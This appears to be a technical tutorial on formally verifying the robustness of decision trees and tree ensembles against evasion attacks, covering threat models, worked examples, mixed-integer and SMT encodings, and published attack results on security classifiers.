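# Verifying decision trees and tree ensembles against adversaries: robustness, stable regions and feature sensitivity

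## Tree classifiers, evasion attacks and proofs about predictions

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that classifies an input by comparing its features with fixed thresholds, one at a time. Banks, hospitals and telecommunications companies use such trees, usually in groups called ensembles, to classify tabular data, which consists of records with one value per column, such as a loan applicant's income and age. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) notes that practitioners often prefer tree ensembles to neural networks for such data. Often, though, the people whose records are classified can change them. Spammers reword their messages, and malware authors rewrite their files. A model's accuracy on past data doesn't show what they can gain by making these changes. Verification computes this, and for tree models the answer can in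 principle be exact.

### Decision trees and ensembles

A tree is either a leaf, which holds a prediction, or an internal node, which holds a feature $f$, a threshold $v$ and two smaller trees. An input $x$ that arrives at a node goes left if $x_f \le v$ and right otherwise, and it continues until it reaches a leaf. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Robustness*, illustrate this with a small tree over two features. Call it the running tree:

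- If $x_1 \le 10$, it predicts $+1$ when $x_2 \le 5$ and $-1$ when $x_2 > 5$.
- If $x_1 > 10$, it predicts $+1$ when $x_2 \le 8$ and $-1$ when $x_2 > 8$.

The input $(12, 7)$ goes right at the first test because 12 exceeds 10, then left because 7 is at most 8, so its class is $+1$. The input $(8, 6)$ goes left and then right, so its class is $-1$.

Single trees seldom predict well enough to be useful, so practitioners combine many. Some ensembles use a majority vote, in which each tree predicts a class and the ensemble outputs the most frequent one. In an additive ensemble, each leaf holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all its trees. With two classes, the usual rule is to predict the positive class when the sum exceeds zero (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015, *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*). Gradient boosting, the method used by the popular XGBoost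 library, produces additive ensembles. XGBoost turns the sum $s$ into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which exceeds one half exactly when $s$ is positive.

Some random forests add up their trees' outputs and others do not. Breiman's original definition of 2001 does not, while the widely used scikit-learn library takes a weighted average, as Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) note in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*. An average is a sum followed by a division, so methods for additive ensembles also apply to it. Voting and summing can give different predictions, so a proof about one rule does not carry over to a model that uses the other. For example, if three trees output $0.1$, $0.1$ and $-1$, the positive class wins the vote two to one, but the sum is $-0.8$, which selects the negative class.

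### Why exact proofs are possible

Each test on the path to a leaf bounds one feature. The inputs that reach the leaf therefore form a box, a region given by one interval per feature, and all get the same output. The tree in the running example has four leaves, so it divides the plane into four boxes. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) defines a tree directly as a finite division of the input space with one output value per part.

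An ensemble also divides the input space into boxes, but more finely than a single tree does. Intersecting the boxes of one leaf from each tree gives either an empty set or another box, on which every tree's output is fixed. Zhao and colleagues state as a lemma that these boxes cover the whole input space without overlapping, and that the ensemble's prediction is constant on each.

Their example is a loan model with three trees that have three, four and two leaves, which makes 24 combinations of leaves. An applicant with income 500, race code 1 and age 40 reaches leaves with the values 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72. These add up to 2.27, which gives a probability of about 0.91 for the positive class. Every applicant with an income from 300 up to 600, a race code below 2 and an age under 50 reaches the same leaves and so gets the same probability. These ranges form a box that contains infinitely many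 inputs, and one sum gives the result for all of them. A claim about all inputs therefore reduces to a claim about a finite list of boxes.

The number of leaf combinations is finite but can be very large. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each have $32^{100}$ combinations, roughly $10^{150}$, though many of the intersections are empty. We can also count cells using thresholds, since a prediction depends only on which side of each threshold the input lies. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) encodes inputs this way, as a string of yes-or-no answers. A feature with $m$ distinct thresholds has $m+1$ distinguishable intervals. The running tree has one threshold on $x_1$ and two on $x_2$, so it has $2 \times 3 = 6$ cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features.

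This difficulty cannot be avoided in general unless P equals NP, because Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input gives an additive ensemble a positive sum is NP-complete. Trained ensembles are often much easier to verify than the worst case. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can hold together, on a model with 100 trees and 2,380 leaves. Most checks took under five seconds, though the model had only four features. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, verified ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8.

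### Evasion, stability and robustness

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model to cause a wrong prediction. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. Its taxonomy of attacks lists published evasion attacks on classifiers for malware, malicious PDF files, Android apps and network intrusions.

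To prove anything about such attacks one first has to say which changes are possible. Write $A(x)$ for the set of all altered versions of $x$ that the attacker could submit in its place. The threat model fixes this set by stating which features the attacker can change, by how much and at what total cost. Let $g$ be the classifier and $f(x)$ the true class of $x$. Calzavara and colleagues then use two definitions:

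- $g$ is **stable** at $x$ if $g(z) = g(x)$ for every $z$ in $A(x)$.
- $g$ is **robust** at $x$ if $g(x) = f(x)$ and $g$ is stable at $x$.

If an attacker can change one feature by at most 1, the running tree is stable at $(12, 7)$, because $x_1$ can fall only to 11, which is still above 10, and $x_2$ can rise only to 8, which still passes the test $x_2 \le 8$. At $(8, 6)$, the attacker can lower $x_2$ to 5, which flips the prediction from $-1$ to $+1$. The tree is therefore unstable at $(8, 6)$, so it is not robust there even if $-1$ is the correct class.

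Accuracy and the robustness score are both shares of a test set $D$, a collection of inputs with known classes:

$$a(g,D)=\frac{|\{x\in D : g(x)=f(x)\}|}{|D|}, \qquad r(g,D)=\frac{|\{x\in D : g \text{ is robust at } x\}|}{|D|}.$$

The robustness score $r$ cannot exceed the accuracy $a$, because both are shares of the same test set and robustness at $x$ requires a correct prediction at $x$. The difference $a - r$ is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but whose prediction an attacker could flip. If the test set consists of $(12, 7)$ with true class $+1$ and $(8, 6)$ with true class $-1$, the tree in the running example has accuracy 1 and a robustness score of 0.5.

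Calzavara and colleagues justify requiring correctness as well as stability with the example of a classifier that always predicts the same class. A malware detector that labels every file benign is stable at every input under every threat model, but it is useless. It isn't robust at any malicious file, because its prediction there is wrong. It is robust at every benign file, however, so if 95 of 100 test files are benign, its robustness score is 0.95. When one class dominates the test set, it therefore helps to look at the scores for each class separately as well.

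### Testing, attacking and proving

Testing a model on a finite sample can miss faults, as Kumar's study shows. The model used data on 7,291 sites in Christchurch to predict whether ground would spread sideways in an earthquake, and it was right on 82.5% of the test sites. One of the rules Kumar checked was that a site more than 2.5 km from a free face (an open edge such as a river bank), under shaking weaker than 0.35 g, should never be predicted to spread. Only four training sites met that condition, and the ground had spread at none of them. The solver found an input that met the condition but to which the model gave a 54% probability of spreading. With so few such sites in the data, a test set was very unlikely to expose the fault.

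An attack searches $A(x)$ for an altered input that gets a different prediction. Finding one is conclusive, because anyone can check it by running the model, but a failed search may only mean that the search was weak. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked support vector machines and neural networks by following the gradient, the direction in which the model's output changes fastest. Tree ensembles have no useful gradient to follow, because their output is constant inside each box and jumps at the edges.

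Kantchelian and colleagues therefore built two searches for trees. One is fast but approximate, and they used it to generate more than 11 million altered examples for training. The other uses an exact optimiser to find the smallest change that flips the prediction. Boosted trees and random forests had competitive accuracy at recognising handwritten digits, but the exact search showed that they were the easiest to fool of the models compared, which included a neural network. An exact search can also show that a model is stable at an input, if the smallest change that flips the prediction is beyond what the attacker can do.

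This is already a proof, and it covers every member of $A(x)$, so it holds whatever the attacker knows. An attacker who has the complete model can choose the best alteration in $A(x)$, and one who knows nothing about the model can do no better. NIST gives a similar reason for studying attackers with full knowledge, which is to test a system against the worst case. It also observes that most defences against attacks on machine learning are relied on because they seem to work in practice, which leaves them open to attacks nobody has tried yet.

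Programs that attempt such proofs are called verifiers. A verifier is sound if everything it declares safe is safe, and complete if it declares safe everything that is safe. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a verifier that never declares anything safe is sound and one that declares everything safe is complete. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) treats soundness as a requirement for all formal methods, but many practical tools give up completeness and accept false alarms.

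Calzavara and colleagues use a quick rule to determine which classes an ensemble can predict within a box of inputs. If more than half of the trees each predict the same class throughout the box, the ensemble's class is certain. Otherwise, the rule treats every class as possible. The rule is sound, since it never excludes a class that can occur, but it is incomplete because it checks each tree separately. Three trees are enough to produce a false alarm. Suppose tree A predicts $+1$ everywhere, tree B predicts $+1$ when $x_1 \le 10$ and $-1$ otherwise, and tree C predicts the opposite of B. The vote is always $+1$, by two to one. In a box with points on both sides of $x_1 = 10$, however, only tree A is constant, so the rule leaves both classes open because it does not account for B and C always disagreeing.

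Some tools combine the two behaviours. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) uses Silva, a verifier that either proves stability or finds a counterexample. If Silva reaches a time limit first, it returns a set that contains every possible class but may also contain others.

Incomplete methods still give useful bounds on robustness. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test inputs correctly, an attack succeeds on 20 of those, and a sound verifier proves stability at another 60. The robustness score is then between 0.60 and 0.70, and only the ten undecided inputs need more work.

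Urban and Miné warn that a tool may be sound only for ideal real numbers, while the deployed program rounds. Kumar ran into this problem because XGBoost stores 32-bit numbers and the solver calculates exactly, so an input right at a threshold could take different branches in the two. Kumar rounded the thresholds and features to 32 bits before solving and checked every counterexample against the real model.

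### Questions about the whole model

Everything so far concerns one input at a time. A data-independent analysis uses the model and the threat model but no test data, and can address two different questions.

A model is stable at an input if no permitted change to that input alters the model's prediction. The stable region is the set of all such inputs, and it depends on how far the attacker can move each feature.

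*Which features can never alter a prediction?* Ahmad and colleagues call a model sensitive to a set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features get different predictions. They call two such inputs a counterexample pair. For the running tree and the feature $x_1$, the inputs $(8, 7)$ and $(12, 7)$ form such a pair, because the tree predicts $-1$ for the first and $+1$ for the second. This basic definition sets no limit on the size of the change, and a single pair anywhere in the input space makes the model sensitive.

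If a model is not sensitive to a set of features, an attacker who controls only those features cannot change the prediction at any input, so the stable region is the entire space. A sensitive model can still be stable at many inputs. The running tree is stable at both $(8, 7)$ and $(12, 7)$, the pair that proves it sensitive, against an attacker who can change only $x_1$, and by at most 1. The same attacker succeeds at $(10, 7)$, because raising $x_1$ to 11 changes the prediction from $-1$ to $+1$.

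Neither analysis uses labels, so neither can show that a prediction is correct. Both also cover inputs that may never occur. For example, Varshney and colleagues trained an ensemble on images of digits and found a counterexample pair in which both images were meaningless blobs.

This suggests defining the attacker first, because every later result holds only for the chosen $A(x)$. The next step is to carry out proofs at the test inputs, which give the robustness score, and then to check how far that score depends on the particular test set. A model is resilient at an input if it is robust there and also stable at every nearby input that could have been sampled instead. The remaining steps are to analyse the whole model and then decide whether to retrain it, constrain it or refuse to classify some inputs. Any change to the model requires new proofs. Kumar retrained the earthquake model under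 constraints that let the prediction move in only one direction as a feature grows. Accuracy fell from 82.5% to 69.3%, and a second verification found that the new model satisfied one of the four rules but still broke the other three.

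## Specifying what the attacker can change

The attacker in the running example could change one feature by at most 1. Real attackers can change some features more easily than others. A spammer can reword a message in seconds but can't make a week-old web domain ten years old.

### Intervals, costs and a budget

Calzavara and colleagues give each feature $f$ an interval $I_f$ of amounts that the attacker can add to it, and a whole-number cost $c_f$ for doing so. A budget $b$ limits the total cost. An altered input $z$ belongs to $A(x)$, the set of possible alterations of $x$, if there is a set of features $F$ such that

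$$z_f - x_f \in I_f \ \text{ for } f \in F, \qquad z_f = x_f \ \text{ for } f \notin F, \qquad \sum_{f \in F} c_f \le b.$$

The attacker may add any amount in a feature's interval to that feature, and each changed feature counts once against the attacker's budget, whatever the size of the change.

Suppose a spam filter uses three features, and a spammer wants to send a message with the values below.

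| Feature | Value | Interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 3 | $[-2, 0]$ | 2 |
| Number of flagged words | 6 | $[-4, 0]$ | 1 |
| Age of the sender's domain, in days | 12 | $[0, 0]$ | 1 |

The interval $[0,0]$ marks a feature that the attacker can't change. With a budget of 2, the spammer can cut links or flagged words but not both, because cutting both would use 3. $A(x)$ is therefore made up of two boxes, one with 1 to 3 links and 6 flagged words, and the other with 3 links and 2 to 6 flagged words.

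Let the filter be a tree that accepts every message from a domain older than 365 days. For younger domains it has two rules:

- With at most 2 links, the message is spam if it has more than 4 flagged words.
- With more than 2 links, the message is spam if it has more than 1 flagged word.

The original message is spam. Cutting links to 1 leaves 6 flagged words, which is still more than 4. Cutting flagged words to 2 leaves 3 links, and 2 flagged words is still more than 1. The filter is stable at this message for a budget of 2. With a budget of 3, the spammer can get the message accepted by cutting it to 2 links and 4 flagged words.

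The same notation covers two standard attackers. An $L_0$ attacker can change a few features by any amount. Each feature has the interval $[-\infty, +\infty]$ and cost 1, and $b$ is the number of features the attacker may change. An $L_\infty$ attacker can change every feature a little. Each feature has the interval $[-\delta, +\delta]$ and cost 1, and $b$ is the total number of features, so the budget doesn't restrict the attacker.

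The cost-and-budget model can't express a limit on Euclidean distance, because its allowance for one feature can't depend on how far another has moved. Under a Euclidean limit of 1, an attacker who moves one feature by 0.8 can still move another by up to 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The model can't express a limit on $L_1$ distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes, for the same reason, although Calzavara and colleagues use an $L_1$ attacker in their introductory example.

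A proof against the $L_\infty$ attacker with the same limit also covers the Euclidean one, because no feature can move further than the total distance. But it must rule out a larger set of alterations. With 48 features, the corners of the $L_\infty$ box are $\sqrt{48}$ (about 7) times as far from $x$ as the Euclidean attacker can go.

### Features, directions and sizes

Deciding which features an attacker controls takes knowledge of the domain. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) sorts the features of five network-intrusion datasets into three groups. An attacker directly controls the packets it sends and can indirectly shift statistics such as connection rates, but has no control over what the remote server returns. Of the 82 features in the HIKARI-2021 dataset, 25 are classed as directly controllable, 32 as indirectly controllable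 and 25 as uncontrollable. Li's attacks changed only directly controllable features, so they probably understate what an attacker could do if patient enough to shift the rates as well.

*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* reports that successful attacks on tree ensembles tend to change a consistent and fairly small set of features. A threat model that wrongly holds even one of these features constant may make a vulnerable model look stable.

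Many features are easier to change in one direction than the other. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) notes that malware authors can insert redundant libraries more easily than they can remove useful ones. For Twitter spam, the paper rates the cost of increasing and decreasing each feature separately. It assigns a negligible cost to increasing the geographical distance that a chain of redirected links covers, and a high cost to decreasing it. The cost-and-budget model can express part of this difference with an asymmetric interval such as $[-0.02, 0.3]$, but it has only one cost per feature, which applies in both directions.

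In *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2020) let the user choose which classes contain attackers. In spam filtering, for example, senders of legitimate mail have no reason to disguise it as spam. If only spammers alter their messages, every legitimate message that the filter classifies correctly counts as robust, however close it lies to a threshold.

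Linked features are harder to handle, because intervals treat them as independent. For example, a sender who adds packets to a connection also adds bytes. Similarly, rotating an image changes all its pixels together. In *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani replace such a change with one interval per pixel. In their example, a pixel of brightness 5 takes the values 6, 2, 3, 1 and 4 as the image rotates by up to 5 degrees in five steps. Its range is therefore 1 to 6, and lighting changes of up to 1 either way widen this to 0 to 7.

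The resulting box contains many images that no rotation could produce, since each pixel can take any value in its range regardless of the others. It may also miss some rotated images, because the ranges come from five sampled angles and a pixel's value could fall outside its range at an angle between them.

The size of a change means little without the feature's scale. Researchers often rescale each feature so that its smallest value in the training data becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. A change of 0.05 is then 5% of the range, or 5,000 bytes for a byte count that ranges from 0 to 100,000. For a yes-or-no feature, a change of 0.05 can't cross a threshold at 0.5, so a small $\delta$ in effect freezes the feature, even if a real attacker could flip it.

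Calzavara and colleagues used this scaling and chose $\delta$ separately for each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Features | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.03 |
| Cod-RNA | 8 | 0.07 |
| Breast cancer | 10 | 0.15 |
| Sensorless | 48 | 0.20 |

Their reason was that an attack of a given size can be too strong for models trained on one dataset and too weak for models trained on another. This is sensible for comparing verification methods, since a test that every model passes or every model fails is uninformative. But the sizes then reflect the models rather than any attacker, so the resulting robustness scores are not estimates of security in use. Calzavara and colleagues themselves call the threat model synthetic.

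### Attackers written as programs

A more flexible approach is to describe the attacker's possible actions and derive the set $A(x)$ from them. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2020) does this with rewriting rules. Each rule names a feature, the range of values in which the rule applies, the amounts the attacker can add, and a cost. The attacker can apply rules in any order and repeat them, as long as the total cost stays within the budget.

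Their example is a tree that predicts $-1$ when $x_2 \le 10$ and $x_1 > 5$, and $+1$ otherwise. The attacker has a budget of 10 and two rules:

- If $x_1$ is between 0 and 10, lower it by up to 1, at cost 5.
- If $x_2$ is between 5 and 10, raise it by up to 1, at cost 4.

The tree predicts $-1$ for the input $(6, 8)$. Pushing $x_2$ above 10 would take three uses of the second rule, and their total cost of 12 exceeds the attacker's budget. The attacker can instead use the first rule once to reach $(5, 8)$, where the tree predicts $+1$.

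Rules extend the cost-and-budget model. Each use of a rule counts against the attacker's budget, so larger changes can cost more. Each rule also has a precondition, so the possible changes can depend on the current value. Two rules for the same feature can assign different costs to raising and lowering it. Each rule changes one feature at a time, but the method accepts any attacker written as an ordinary program, and a program could add a packet and its bytes in one step.

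The threat model of Chen and colleagues gives a permitted range for each feature value, and they consider it as expressive as such rules. This is hard to accept in full, because separate ranges do not limit the total cost across features, and the paper leaves budgets for groups of features to future work.

Rules are difficult to analyze because nobody has a simple formula for $A(x)$. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese built TreeCert, a tool that translates the tree and the attacker into a program and derives inequalities that hold however the attacker acts. In the example, if the attacker uses the first rule $n_1$ times and the second $n_2$ times, then $5n_1 + 4n_2 \le 10$, the altered $x_1$ is at least $6 - n_1$, and the altered $x_2$ is at most $8 + n_2$. These inequalities rule out $x_2 > 10$ but allow $x_1 \le 5$, so TreeCert correctly warns that the attacker may succeed. The tool is sound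 but can raise false alarms.

One experiment used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Among other changes, the rules let people overstate their age or working hours, up to certain limits, and each increase of 1 used 10 units of the attack budget. The tree's error rate was 14% without an attack, 17% with a budget of 20 and 20% with a budget of 80. TreeCert's estimates on this and two other datasets were at most 2 percentage points too high. On the census data it always finished within an hour, whereas an exact method took three times as long with each increase in the budget and needed more than 12 hours at a budget of 100. TreeCert handles only single trees. Its designers set the rules by looking at the data, and they note that a real application would need domain experts to define the threats.

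### Attacks on security classifiers

In recent experiments, small changes to the features often fooled tree-based security models. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained random forests and XGBoost models on one dataset of phishing web addresses and three of network traffic. The attacker could change every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. For each attack, they report the model's accuracy on 300 test inputs, averaged over change sizes from 0 to that maximum.

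| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | Average under ZOO | Average under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 |
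| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 |

Under the same threat model, the XGBoost phishing model looks almost perfectly robust against ZOO and very weak against Square Attack. ZOO nudges each feature slightly to estimate which direction will worsen the model's performance most, but the estimate is usually zero inside a leaf's box. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that make the model perform worse. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not make it more effective against the phishing model.

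Li used a more restricted attacker, who could change only the directly controllable features and never had access to the target model. The attacker trained an XGBoost model on public data, found alterations that fooled it, and tried them on the target, a gradient-boosted ensemble built with LightGBM. On HIKARI-2021, these alterations flipped 35% of the target's correct predictions when each feature could change by 1% of its range, and 53% when it could change by half its range. Li regards changes below 15% as plausible for most traffic statistics and uses changes of 30% or more to explore an upper limit.

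The success rate, averaged over all sizes, was between 32% and 48% on four datasets but only 7.5% on the fifth, RT-IoT2022. A second attack, which estimated directions from larger random steps, did better on all five and reached 21% on RT-IoT2022. The weakness that severely limited ZOO may explain part of the difference.

Both studies altered rows of data without sending any traffic. Rajhans and Khawarey warn that some of their altered records could not come from a real connection, because the byte and packet counts would not match. Li did not enforce such links between features either, and the altered counts could be fractions. When Li rounded them to whole numbers on one dataset, the success rate stayed the same for the smallest changes but fell by 22–26% for changes of 15% or more. These figures show that the models' predictions are fragile within the stated limits, but they don't measure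 how often real intruders would succeed. A stronger search could find more failures within those limits, but not fewer.

### Threat models that are too narrow or too wide

Let $A_{\text{real}}(x)$ be the set of inputs the attacker can really produce from $x$. If the threat model is too wide, so that $A(x)$ contains $A_{\text{real}}(x)$ along with other inputs, a proof of stability still holds for the real attacker, but a successful attack found under the model may be impossible in practice. If $A(x)$ is too narrow and includes only part of $A_{\text{real}}(x)$, any successful attack found is possible in practice, but a proof of stability may not cover a real alteration that changes the prediction.

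The threat model for the spam filter can go wrong both ways. The filter is provably stable at the example message for a budget of 2. But if the spammer can buy a domain that is two years old, the filter accepts the message with no other change. The proof is correct but doesn't cover this attack, because the threat model held the domain's age fixed. Suppose instead that the domain's age is fixed, but the message needs at least 5 flagged words to serve the spammer's purpose. The attack at budget 3 leaves only 4, so the spammer would never use it. With the interval for flagged words corrected to $[-1, 0]$, the filter is stable at this message for every budget.

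An attacker model can also be too wide for one feature and too narrow for another. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with four data points and an $L_\infty$ attacker, who can move each point anywhere within a square around it. The best split against that attacker has a robustness score of 75%. The realistic attacker can raise the first feature further than the square allows but can't move the second as far. Against this attacker, the same split scores only 50%, while a different split scores 100%.

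When the attacker's limits are uncertain, it makes sense to use two threat models, one that surely includes every change the attacker can make and one that includes only changes the attacker can surely make. Allowing more changes can never raise a robustness score, so the score against the real attacker lies between the scores for these two models. If those scores are far apart, the next step is to learn more about the attacker, since a better verifier can't close the gap.

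## Proving robustness for individual inputs

Running the model once shows whether its prediction at an input is correct, so the remaining step in checking robustness is to prove that the prediction is stable. The model's output is constant on each of finitely many boxes, so the task is to find which boxes the attacker can reach.

### A single tree

Suppose an attacker can move both features of the running tree by up to 1. The altered versions of the input $(9.5, 6)$ fill the box $[8.5, 10.5] \times [5, 7]$. To verify the tree, pass this whole box down it instead of a single point:

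- At the root, the threshold $x_1 = 10$ cuts the box in two. The part with $x_1 \le 10$ goes left and the rest goes right.
- On the left, the threshold $x_2 = 5$ cuts again. Inputs with $x_2 = 5$ reach a leaf that predicts $+1$, and the others reach a leaf that predicts $-1$.
- On the right, every input has $x_2 \le 8$, so they all reach a leaf that predicts $+1$.

The tree predicts $-1$ for the original input, but the box reaches two leaves that predict $+1$, so the tree is unstable at this input. At $(12, 7)$, the same attacker's box is $[11, 13] \times [6, 8]$. No threshold on its path from the root splits this box, so it reaches only one leaf and the tree is stable there.

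This check is sound and complete, since every leaf it reaches contains at least one input that the attacker can produce. It visits each node at most once, so its running time is linear in the size of the tree. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) also uses the leaf boxes to compute how far an attacker must move the input to change the prediction. For each leaf, it measures the gap between the input and the leaf's interval on every feature, and the largest gap is the $L_\infty$ distance to the leaf. The two $+1$ leaves are 1 and 0.5 away from $(9.5, 6)$, so the tree is stable at this input if the attacker's limit is at most 0.5, and unstable for any larger limit.

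Costs and a budget are no harder to handle in a single tree. For each leaf with a different prediction, list the features whose values lie outside the leaf's box, check that the attacker's intervals allow the necessary changes, and add up the costs. Take the spam message with 3 links, 6 flagged words and a 12-day-old domain. The filter has three leaves that accept messages:

- One needs a domain older than 365 days, and the spammer can't change the domain's age.
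- One needs at most 2 links and at most 4 flagged words. Both changes are possible, at a total cost of 3.
- One needs more than 2 links and at most 1 flagged word. The spammer can remove only 4 of the 6 flagged words, so this leaf is out of reach at any budget.

The smallest budget that allows a successful attack is therefore 3, which agrees with the earlier result that the filter is stable at this message for a budget of 2.

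### Why ensembles are harder

Consider an additive ensemble of three trees:

- $T_1$ outputs $+1$ if $x_1 < 5$ and $-2$ otherwise.
- $T_2$ outputs $-0.5$ if $x_1 < 5$ and $+3$ otherwise.
- $T_3$ outputs $-3$ if $x_2 < 2$ and $0$ otherwise.

At $(4.8, 3)$ the trees output $1$, $-0.5$ and $0$, which sum to 0.5, so the model predicts the positive class. Suppose the attacker can move $x_1$ by up to 0.5 but cannot change $x_2$, so $x_1$ ranges from 4.3 to 5.3. If we pass this box down each tree separately, it reaches both leaves of $T_1$ and $T_2$, but only the leaf of $T_3$ with output 0.

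A quick test adds up the smallest output the box reaches in each tree. If the total is positive, no alteration can make the real sum negative, so the model is stable. Here the total is $-2 - 0.5 + 0 = -2.5$, so the test is inconclusive. However, the $-2$ requires $x_1 \ge 5$ and the $-0.5$ requires $x_1 < 5$, so no input gives both. The only possible sums are $1 - 0.5 + 0 = 0.5$ and $-2 + 3 + 0 = 1$. Both are positive, so the model is stable at $(4.8, 3)$.

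The quick test is sound and takes linear time, but an exact answer depends on which leaves can occur together. Kantchelian and colleagues showed that finding an exact answer is hard in general by encoding 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, as a question about an additive ensemble. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values to the variables satisfies every clause.

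A list of $m$ clauses can be turned into an ensemble of $m$ trees, one per clause. Each tree tests the clause's three variables in turn and treats a feature value above 0.5 as true. The clause is false on exactly one path, whose leaf has the value $-m$. All the other leaves have the value $+1$. The trees' outputs sum to $m$ if an assignment satisfies every clause, and to at most $-m + (m-1) = -1$ if it breaks at least one. The ensemble therefore has an input with a positive sum exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses.

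This makes stability at a single input hard to decide too. If the input has a negative sum and the attacker can set every feature freely, the model is unstable there exactly when the clauses have a solution. The trees in the proof are only three levels deep, so the problem is hard even at that depth. It becomes easy when each tree has a single test and the attacker's allowed changes form one box. We can then group the trees by feature, find the smallest total for each feature separately, and add these up.

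Chen, Zhang and colleagues give a more precise bound. For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, exact verification takes time

$$\min\{O(n^K),\; O((2Kn)^d)\}.$$

The problem therefore becomes exponentially hard only when there are many trees and many features. The second term is a polynomial of degree 4 for Kumar's earthquake model, which has four features, but the bound is of no practical use for a small image with 784 pixels.

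### Mixed-integer programs

Kantchelian and colleagues turn the search for the smallest successful alteration into a mixed-integer linear program. This is a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi and SCIP can then solve it. The encoding has five parts:

1. Each distinct test in the ensemble gets a variable $p$, which is 1 if the altered input passes the test and 0 if it fails. Trees that contain the same test share the variable.
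2. Tests on the same feature have to agree. If a feature has thresholds $\tau_1 < \dots < \tau_k$, a value below one threshold is also below every larger one, so $p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_k$.
3. Each leaf gets a variable between 0 and 1, and the variables in each tree add up to 1. At every node with test variable $p$, the leaves on the "pass" side add up to at most $p$ and those on the "fail" side to at most $1-p$. Together these constraints force the variable of the leaf that the input reaches to be 1 and all the others in that tree to be 0.
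4. The sum of each leaf's output times its variable must have the opposite sign to the original prediction.
5. The objective is the distance between the original input and the altered one. This depends only on which side of each threshold the altered value lies, because the cheapest way to get there is to stop right at the edge.

In the three-tree example there are two tests, $x_1 < 5$ with variable $p_1$ and $x_2 < 2$ with variable $p_2$. $T_1$ and $T_2$ share $p_1$, which rules out the impossible combination that spoiled the quick test. Substituting the leaf variables reduces the ensemble's sum to

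$$1 - 0.5\,p_1 - 3\,p_2.$$

This can be zero or negative only if $p_2 = 1$. If the attacker can't change $x_2$, then $p_2 = 0$, so the program has no solution and the model is stable. If the attacker can change both features, the solver returns the smallest successful change, which lowers $x_2$ by just over 1.

The method is sound and complete apart from rounding. Kantchelian and colleagues represented "just past the threshold" by a margin of $10^{-4}$, about the size of the solver's numerical tolerance.

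It also handles more kinds of attacker than the other methods here. The objective can be the $L_0$, $L_1$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ distance, so it covers the Euclidean attackers that the cost-and-budget model can't express. For a cost-and-budget attacker, we fix the variables of all tests whose outcome the attacker can't change within its intervals, minimise the total cost of the changed features, and compare the result with the budget. Extra constraints can link features. For example, one equation can require exactly one of $K$ yes-or-no features to be "yes".

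SMT solvers can answer the same yes-or-no question. Kumar encoded each tree as nested if-then-else expressions and summed the expressions. XGBoost also adds a constant, the base score, which it stores separately from the trees. An encoding built from the trees alone may therefore describe a different model. A base score of $-0.6$ would turn the three-tree sum of 0.5 into $-0.1$ and reverse the prediction.

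Exact solvers can be very slow. Kantchelian and colleagues trained one model of 1,000 trees on altered examples to make it harder to attack, and their solver was still running after a day on a six-core machine. This is probably partly because the minimum can be much lower when fractions are allowed than when only whole numbers are. If $p_2$ may be a fraction in the three-tree program, then $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 1/6$ bring the sum to zero. This counts as a change of only 1/6 to $x_2$, but the true minimum is 1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this relaxation on boosted ensembles for nine datasets. The distances it proved safe were all less than a third of the true ones, and on the larger models it took almost as long as the exact program.

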